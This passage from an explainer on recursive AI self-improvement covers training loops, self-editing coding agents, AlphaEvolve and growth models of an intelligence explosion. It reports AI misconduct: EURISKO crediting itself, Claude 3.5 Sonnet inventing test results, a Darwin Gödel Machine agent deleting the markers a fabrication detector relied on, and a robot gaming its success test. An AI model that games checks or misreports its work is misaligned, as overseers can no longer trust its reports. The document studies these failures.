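Lin then ran chains of ten short runs, each starting from the model the previous run had produced. With REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, the 7-billion-weight model ended with a success rate of 11.8%. The rate rose to 22.2% when Lin saved the best version from each run and stopped the next run soon after the step at which that version had appeared. Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO gave 20.7%. Even with GRPO, the success rate fell by about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each run. Penalties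 for moving too far from the model's earlier weights did not prevent the collapse.

But DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for far longer, and its mathematics score rose fivefold, so long training on a model's own answers does not always cause collapse. Developers can limit the damage by testing each version on problems outside the training set and keeping the best one.

### Which signals work best

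Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement by how reliable they are. Reported gains broadly follow the same order:

| Signal | Main weakness | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Covers only formal statements | AlphaProof added about 100 million proofs to 100,000 human ones |
| Program tests and answer keys | Bad programs or reasoning can pass | R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME |
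| Judge | Can be wrong or gamed | Self-rewarding Llama 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval, with no gain in mathematics |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | Rewards confident mistakes | Tan and colleagues' self-rewarding baselines did worse than verified rewards |

Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The results in the table come from different models and tasks, so readers cannot tell from them how much of each gain is due to the signal. Tan and colleagues' evidence is better because they compared signals on the same tasks. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agreement worked about as well as real outputs, but only with a filter that ran every program.

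The most reliable training signals cover the fewest tasks. A proof checker cannot assess a business plan, so training on such tasks may have to use a less reliable signal, such as the model's confidence in its own answer. Developers are trying to build more checkable tasks, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this work depends heavily on scarce experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that building them too quickly would "just produce slop".

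A good signal also doesn't show that the goal is worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can be stable, honest and reliably checked while working on a question that no longer matters. They argue that noticing this requires a view from outside the loop.

### New ability, or ability the model already had?

Another objection is that the model learns nothing new even though its scores rise. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it may just make those answers more likely.

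Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure is called pass@k. If a model writes n answers and c of them are right, the chance that a random set of k includes at least one right answer is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Yue and colleagues found that, on average across all the problems, trained models did better than their base models with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that the training they studied made models more efficient without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

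Narrowing can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model is given ten problems. It solves each of five problems on 10% of attempts, each of three others on 1%, and the last two never. After training, it solves each of the first five on 80% of attempts and never solves the others. Its average score on a single attempt rises from about 5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 78% of the problems on average, while the trained model solves 50%.

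One reply is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if a judge model also approved the reasoning, and found that the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested. Their result depends on the judge being reliable.

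Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Training had also improved Singh and colleagues' model when its answers were chosen by vote over many attempts.

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades, so they can do more than repeat what people have written. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied the new ability, because the systems also rely on long searches, tools and checks. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had already found new mathematical constructions without changing its language model's weights. The model proposed programs, and FunSearch kept those that an evaluator scored highly.

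The distinction between new and existing ability also becomes less useful as problems get longer. Suppose a particular proof is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. The model then has about a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of writing the whole proof. If training raises each probability to 99.9%, the chance rises to 37%. In one sense the base model could already write the proof, but the chance was too small for anyone to ever see it happen.

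For self-improvement, the risk is that training narrows the model's answers and uses up the rare successes that the next round needs.

### Conditions for learning without limit

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out conditions for what he calls "boundless Socratic learning". As Chen and colleagues summarise them, a system that receives nothing from outside can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the intended goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. Receiving nothing from outside is stricter than running without human review, because a robot laboratory could operate with no people and still get new information from every experiment.

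The failures described above violate these conditions. When a model rewards its own confident mistakes, its feedback no longer matches the goal. When rare cases disappear, or a proposer keeps setting similar problems, the model's experience becomes too narrow. The remaining condition, capacity, depends partly on computing power. In Go, a system can meet all three conditions because the rules always determine who has won. Schaul suggests using language games to provide useful feedback and broad experience elsewhere.

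Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argues that language models cannot improve themselves without limit in this way. In the argument, the training data in round t is a mixture:

$$P'_t=\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

P is the real data, Qₜ is the current model's output, and αₜ is the share of fresh real data. The argument assumes that this share falls towards zero, which Zenil takes to be what full autonomy requires. It also assumes that the model trains to imitate the mixture, and that each round adds a random error because the sample is finite. The average of the model's output, μₜ, then follows

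$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_t)\mu_t+\alpha_t\mu_P+\xi_t$$

where μ_P is the average of the real data and ξₜ is the new error. With a fixed share of real data, each round pulls the model part of the way back, as the six real people did in the bell-curve example. As the share approaches zero, the pull disappears and the errors add up. Zenil extends the argument to groups of models that learn from one another, which he expects to settle on their shared errors.

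The conclusion doesn't apply to systems that break these assumptions. A developer who keeps all the old data is not training on Zenil's mixture, which contains only fresh real data and the latest model's output. Neither is a system that uses an outside check. If the check gives each answer x a weight w(x), such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the model learns from

$$P_w(x)=\frac{w(x)\,Q_t(x)}{Z}$$

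where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Even if there is no new human data, the check supplies information that the model did not have. Zenil uses the same kind of formula for selected data, and says that the selection should count as part of the learning system.

Zenil explicitly exempts tasks where a formal, executable environment determines the truth, as in games and formal mathematics. For other tasks, he expects a learned judge to degrade along with the model, and the model to exploit any simple fixed measure. That is a serious objection to unlimited improvement in open-ended fields, though it doesn't rule out large but limited gains from imperfect checks, which program tests have already produced. Zenil also describes recent frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models.

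Zenil adds that a model trained on a set of observations cannot contain more information about their source than the observations do. This limits which facts a model can learn. For example, a model cannot work out the result of a drug trial that nobody has run, however long it reasons. But it does not limit how well a model can use the facts it has. AlphaGo Zero developed all its skill from rules that fit on a page.

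Outside checks can therefore keep a loop improving, but they can also slow it down. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work Transformer cites, compare DeepMind's AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also learned through repeated practice, but this has taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast each round of learning can go.

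## Can an AI system rewrite its own code and training process?

The self-improvement loops described so far change the data a model learns from, but not the training code, the harness or the rules for choosing between versions. A system that could improve these parts might also become better at improving itself, which is the step Good's argument depends on.

### Early attempts

Around 1980, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries. One heuristic was to look for specialised versions of any concept that was usually useless but occasionally very useful. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could rewrite other heuristics, or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth rating, which affected how much the program relied on it.

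Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a war game in which every player has the same budget. He won the US national tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he removed bad ideas by hand between runs and took about 60% of the credit. EURISKO also produced an early case of reward hacking. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the creators listed for other heuristics' discoveries.

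Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why such programs stall. An earlier program of Lenat's had invented mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code, which worked because a small change to such code often produces another sensible concept. Heuristics needed longer code, in which most small changes produce nonsense. Lenat designed a new language for EURISKO in which heuristics were short, but the program did not make that improvement itself. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he thought programs like EURISKO knew too little to keep making discoveries.

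In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a machine that would never make a bad change to itself. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine works on its task while a second program searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

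$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid\text{switch now}\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[U\mid\text{keep searching}\right]$$

where U is the total reward it will collect from then on. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that it might find later, so the machine would pass up a small improvement if waiting promised more.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that for most changes to a real AI system, nobody can prove a benefit. A new tool for running tests might help an agent built on one language model and hinder an agent built on another. No known axioms predict which will happen, but an experiment can show it.

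### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, whose small Python harness gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
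2. A model reads the records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in one of the two experiments the most promising agents went on to 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it works, even if it scored lower than its parent.

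After the system had produced 80 child agents, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Current systems score far higher, but the agents' changes to their own code are still instructive. The agents learned to view files by line, to replace one passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

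Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest working version, one poor edit made later progress harder. In another comparison, only the original agent made edits, and progress slowed early.

The improvements also carried over to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the one that the system had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

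The language model's weights never changed. The system learned to get more out of the same model, which limits how much it can improve. People also set the tasks, the archive rules and the method for choosing parents in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and so change the model, but they did not try this because of the cost. One run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

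They also assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at editing itself. A successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, drops this assumption. Ren and colleagues describe how it judges an agent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{CMP}(a)=\frac{S_a}{S_a+F_a}$$

Here S and F are the tasks that agent a's family has solved and failed. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, where a clade is the biological term for an ancestor and its descendants. If one agent solves 40% of its tasks but its family solves only 25%, while another solves 30% and its family 45%, the Huxley–Gödel Machine would usually choose the second agent as the next parent. Other successors, including Hyperagents, let the agents edit the procedure for making edits as well.

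### A report of tests that never ran

While working with these agents, Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up test results. After a long session, it would write out a command to run tests and a convincing printout showing that all six had passed, without having run any, and then announce that it had fixed the problem.

The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce fabricated tool calls. To detect them, the harness attached special markers to every real tool call. A model that imitated a tool call in plain text tended to copy the markers too, so markers in the text suggested fabrication. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 and told the agents not to change the markers.

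One agent reached a perfect score after only two edits in its line of descent by removing the code that added the markers. The model could still invent test results, but the detector found nothing because the model no longer had any markers to copy. Another agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting claims about tools that it had not used, so selection by score alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

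The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They found this case because the archive keeps every change and a person could read the edit. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, lists similar problems from two years of such work, including agents that find ways around their constraints and changes that pass benchmarks but fail in practice.

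### When the evaluator changes too

Even when nobody cheats, agents can outgrow a fixed benchmark, and some work, such as writing research papers, has no benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

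Scores would be impossible to compare if the evaluator kept changing, so the search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the system edits copies of that evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as code changes that a project accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the best copy replaces the current evaluator if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

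A copy could also win by luck after a short test. The system guards against this by ranking candidates on a cautious estimate of their success rate:

$$\text{BB}_{\epsilon}=\text{Quantile}_{\epsilon}\left[\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)\right]$$

S and F are the numbers of successes and failures, and the Beta distribution describes which true success rates are plausible given those numbers. With ε at 5%, the candidate's true success rate is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate is about 64% for nine successes in ten attempts and about 73% for 80 in 100, so the candidate with the longer record ranks higher.

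The researchers tested the method on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The benchmark's tests and an evolving code reviewer guided the search. The best resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators. The same model in a basic harness solved 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort. These results are strong because the final scores came from the benchmark's tests, without input from the evolving reviewer.

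The evidence is weaker for work that only a judge can grade. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that the panel scoring the system's mathematical proofs included a grader that the system itself had evolved. Without that grader, the evolved proof writer averaged 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 averaged by a human-designed system.

The Red Queen machine comes closer than its predecessors to open-ended self-improvement, but people still choose a fixed set of examples for judging which evaluator is better. These examples are meant to keep the system from simply lowering its standards. The model's weights and the code that runs the search also stay fixed.

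### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar search to improve other programs instead of its own harness. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe people deciding what to improve and the system working out how. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, shows it to a Gemini model along with other good versions and their scores, and asks for a change. It then runs, scores and stores the changed program, and repeats the process. A fast model suggests most of the changes, and a slower, more capable one occasionally suggests better ones.

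One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve tested new rules in a simulator and found a short formula that matches jobs to machines better. After Google adopted the formula across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

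AlphaEvolve also sped up part of Gemini's training. Training multiplies enormous grids of numbers, which the software has to cut into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the pieces, which made this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The optimization work took days instead of months. The models that benefited include those that power AlphaEvolve, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

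These two figures also show how much was left to gain. If the operation now runs 1.23 times as fast and originally took up a share f of training time, then

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,\qquad f\approx0.05$$

Even if the operation had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter, so larger savings require improvements to many parts of the process. By 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips. In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a kind of work that had previously taken people months.

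AlphaEvolve is a working example of a model improving the process that makes its successors. But a 1% shorter training run makes the next Gemini better at finding improvements only if Google uses the time saved to build a better model. Novikov and colleagues swapped the models underlying AlphaEvolve and found that it works better with stronger ones, but nearly all of the difference between one Gemini and the next comes from work other than AlphaEvolve's.

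### Training a model with no human in the loop

Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon automated a larger part of the process. In *A-Evolve-Training*, they gave AI agents the job of post-training Nvidia's Nemotron, a model with 30 billion weights. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. The goal was to do well in a public competition in which models solve logic puzzles by working out hidden rules.

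In each round, eight identical agents start from the same code, which people had written and checked. One runs the code unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each try a different kind of change, for example to the data or the training schedule. They edit the code, launch the training, fix errors and test the results. Another agent then summarises all eight results, and a "meta agent" rewrites the instructions for the next round.

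The agents keep no memory between rounds, and winning code never replaces the starting code. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialist agents that handed half-finished work to one another, as people do. That failed because unnoticed side effects piled up and made it impossible to tell which change had helped.

After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on the competition's public leaderboard. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The agents were also using an internal test to judge their progress:

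| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the internal score jumped but the leaderboard score hardly moved. Most of the jump came from equation puzzles, the model's weakest subject, where extra training had raised the score from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. When the agents then gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal test was no longer a good guide. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one, such as a better balance between subjects.

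Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. They are partly right, since the system identified when the internal test stopped being useful and which subject was responsible. But people had already told the meta agent, in rules it could not edit, to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. The system also could not have identified the problem without the leaderboard, which came from outside.

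Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once, on one model and one type of puzzle. The system also received the leaderboard results after every round, so its final score is not a fully independent test, and a difference of 0.01 between rounds could be luck. They have since used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

Still, the agents ran the whole campaign without help once people had set it up. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that also diagnoses training problems and proposes fixes, but by design a person must approve each training run.

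A-Evolve-Training improved the Nemotron model, but that model did not do the research. The agents in the fourth round were no more capable than those in the first, and only their instructions had changed.

### Changing the weights directly

None of these systems directly edits chosen weights in a model, as a programmer edits a line of code. This would be difficult because a model such as Nemotron has 30 billion weights, and none is labeled with its function. Ordinary training avoids the problem by adjusting all the weights together.

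Researchers can make some precise edits to a model. A well-known 2022 method changes a few weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But people designed that method, and replacing a fact is much simpler than improving a model's judgment. As early as 1993, Schmidhuber proposed networks that alter their own weights, and later versions work on small problems.

A model can more easily change its weights by writing training examples or training code, because this doesn't require understanding what each weight does. In SEAL, which MIT researchers built in 2025, a model reads a new text, writes training examples from it and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that most improve the model's answers afterwards, so the model learns to write more useful ones. After many updates, the model began to forget earlier material.

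### Did the improver improve?

All the systems described here produced something better than they started with, but that alone does not make them recursive. To measure how often researchers test for recursion, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement. They found 114 that reported building and testing an improvement loop, and 90 of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

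| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| A test of the final system beyond the tasks that guided its development | 81 of 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing between versions | 54 of 90 |
| At least two complete runs of the loop, with a test of each result | 20 of 90 |
| A comparison of old and new improvers from the same start, with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

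The first row uses a loose standard, since it includes studies whose tests were only partly separate and studies that did not report whether they were. An AI assistant did much of the classifying and tended to rate tests as more independent than they were. In a random sample, human checks lowered the second row's share from 60% to 45% and the third row's from 22% to 14%.

These tests matter because selection alone can create the appearance of progress. Suppose that a system tries N changes, none of which helps, and measures each with some random error. It keeps a change whenever the measured score sets a new record. On average, the number of changes it keeps and the improvement it appears to make are

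$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma\,m_{N+1}$$

where σ is the typical size of the error and m is the expected highest value among N+1 draws from a standard bell curve. With 99 useless changes, the system keeps about four and appears to improve by 2.5σ. If scores typically vary by two points, that is a five-point gain from nothing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points, more than chance would be expected to produce. On a test of 60 tasks, the score of an agent that solves 20% of them typically varies by about five points by chance, so the best of 80 useless edits would appear to gain about 13. The system's harness, the code around the model, also helped a model that had played no part in the search.

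Other gains are smaller on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a related system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search but by only 10 to 13 points on two other sets. In a robotics project, the system kept accepting new skills because each passed its tests. But the robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the zone that counted as success, and it never completed its actual task in 123 rounds.

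Even a large, repeatable gain on new tasks doesn't show that the improver got better. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A better improver means that, for the same s,

$$g(s,\ I_{\text{new}})>g(s,\ I_{\text{old}})$$

In an ordinary run, the system and the improver change together, so researchers see the old improver work only on the old system and the new improver only on the new one. Suppose any improver would gain 0.1 on system A and 0.8 on system B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good, even though the two are equally able. The error can also go the other way, because a better improver may achieve smaller gains once the easy ones have been made.

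The Darwin Gödel Machine did better over the whole run when the editor could change than when the original agent made every edit. This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the two runs soon contained different agents, and the full system may have done better partly because it reached code that was easier to improve.

A swap test would settle this. The old and new improvers would work on identical copies of one system, as in the comparisons behind the MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE² results described earlier. The copies must be identical because even two systems with the same score may differ in how easy they are to improve. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the first and last agents could each edit a copy of the original harness. A-Evolve-Training would need a new competition, since its latest instructions already contain lessons about the old one. To show that improvement compounds, researchers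 would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the new improver's advantage keeps growing.

In the few swap tests so far, the newer improver has usually done better. STOP, one of the earliest such systems, starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on itself. The rewritten improver was better than the original when the language model was GPT-4, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

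## What would make self-improvement accelerate without further human help?

In the MetaRSI-v1 comparison, the improver got better while progress slowed. For progress to speed up, each improvement must help the system find the next one by enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding it. Economists and AI researchers have tried to quantify this condition.

### Three meanings of escape velocity

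A rocket at escape velocity can switch off its engine and never fall back to Earth. People who apply the term to AI may have any of three claims in mind:

- Progress is *self-sustaining* if it continues without human input, or with human input that no longer grows.
- Progress is *accelerating* if each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before.
- Progress is *explosive* if the equation that describes it reaches infinity by a definite date. This is the mathematical sense of "singularity".

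Self-sustaining progress can keep slowing down without ever stopping. Progress can also accelerate while a growing staff still does much of the research, in which case it isn't self-sustaining. And it can accelerate without being explosive. For example, if the nth doubling of ability takes 12/n months, the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time for all the doublings is infinite, so ability stays finite on every date.

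### The chain reaction and the ratio

Yudkowsky explains the threshold by comparing AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, one split leads to a total of about ten before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows 117-fold after 50 generations. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was about 1.0006. Had it been 0.9994, a very small difference, the reaction would have died out. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

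The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, instead described the speed of improvement as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of that effort comes from the system itself. Even after the crossover, the system's ability takes less and less time to double only if the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance grows faster than the ability does.

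The chain reaction has a sharp threshold, but in its simple form k stays constant as the system improves. Bostrom's ratio lets effort and difficulty change, but it has no threshold until someone specifies how they change. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes one of Yudkowsky's cases with diminishing returns, in which each round returns only the logarithm of the round before. Starting from a million, the next three rounds return 13.8, 2.6 and 0.97, and later rounds return nothing.

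Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the two pictures. His version of k is

$$R=\frac{\chi a}{h}$$

where a is how strongly a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of further research, and h is how quickly research gets harder. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. Above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade.

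Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a chain reaction. A company that buys more chips or hires more researchers will progress faster, but in the simplest version of Burtsev's model this leaves R unchanged. A loop can also pass the threshold of R = 1 before anyone notices, because gains grow slowly when R is just above 1. The speed of growth depends on how long each new system takes to build. If R is 1.2, an extra gain today grows by at most 20% per development cycle, however quickly the research itself goes.

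Burtsev adds that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. For example, if two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gets another 0.4 from the other's results, together they have an R of 1.1.

### The standard model

Most economic work on the subject starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it as

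$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the software, measured, for example, by how much research a fixed set of chips can do in a day. The left side is A's proportional growth rate, E is research effort, and θ sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 41% faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, progress from the same effort slows by 29% each time A doubles.

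Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. When every gain reaches the next system, r is the same number as Burtsev's R.

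Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| λ−β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Five doublings in all | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 41 months | No limit on A after about 64 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months | Steady doubling |
| −0.3 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 95 months | Ever slower, but never stops |

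The 64 months is the sum of the whole series, 12 + 9.7 + 7.9 and so on, which equals 12/(1−0.812). Progress is self-sustaining in all three rows because AI does all the research, but it accelerates only in the first. In this model, any progress that accelerates is also explosive, though it can still be slow. If the first doubling took ten years and later doubling times shrank by the same ratio, progress would take 53 years to reach infinity.

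No real process could follow the first row to its end. The twentieth doubling would take about a week and the fortieth less than three hours, but a single large training run takes weeks or months. A fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second, and some algorithm must be the best one for those chips. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. Ho and Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

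The equation therefore stops being true before it reaches infinity, and the number of doublings before then is what matters in practice. Burtsev makes the same point with a version of the equation in which research gets much harder as ability nears the limit of a given approach. R then falls below 1 again and the chain reaction ends, though a new approach could raise the limit.

### Estimates of r

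Estimating r requires data on how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew. The best data come from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run to find these updates. From these records, Epoch AI estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

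Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but not significantly so in any of them. For each field, the researchers had a single average rate of improvement and measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. They estimated r at only about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems unusually productive.

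Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the same kind of evidence, comparing the rate of software progress in several fields with the growth in research effort. In a companion paper, Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would die out at the low end of that range and accelerate sharply at the high end.

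For language models, the answer depends on how one measures effort. When Ho and Whitfill counted published papers, even the low end of their 90% interval for r was above 1. They then tried OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the field had improved about threefold. They gave computing a weight ε of about 0.67 and staff the rest. In terms of continuous growth rates g, this makes

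$$r=\frac{g_A}{\varepsilon\,g_K+(1-\varepsilon)\,g_L}=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

where K is computing and L is labour.

Neither measure is good. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as computer vision, and counting OpenAI's inputs leaves out everything it learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill think that academic effort probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, in which case the true r would be higher. They also doubt that the model measures the right thing. It treats improving AI as equivalent to adding researchers, but even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little.

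*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) more directly estimates how much each new model raises research productivity. By its rough calibration, productivity would have to rise 15% for each point on an index of AI capability for self-improvement to accelerate. One point is about the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Even a fourfold total speed-up, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate, would work out to only 9% per point. But the effect per point is probably growing, according to the paper.

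Together these estimates put r near 1, but the errors are large enough that it could be above or below 1. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and the supply of chips kept growing. An AI system improving itself on fixed hardware would face different conditions.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If AI supplied a million times as much thinking but no more chips, most of the new ideas might have to wait for a test. How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the formula

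$$F=\left[\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing power and thinking can replace each other. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of computing power. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits F no matter how much thinking there is.

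Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the condition for explosive growth. In the notation used above, and with computing power fixed, it becomes

$$\lambda>\beta\ \ (\sigma>1),\qquad (1-\gamma)\lambda>\beta\ \ (\sigma=1),\qquad \beta<0\ \ (\sigma<1)$$

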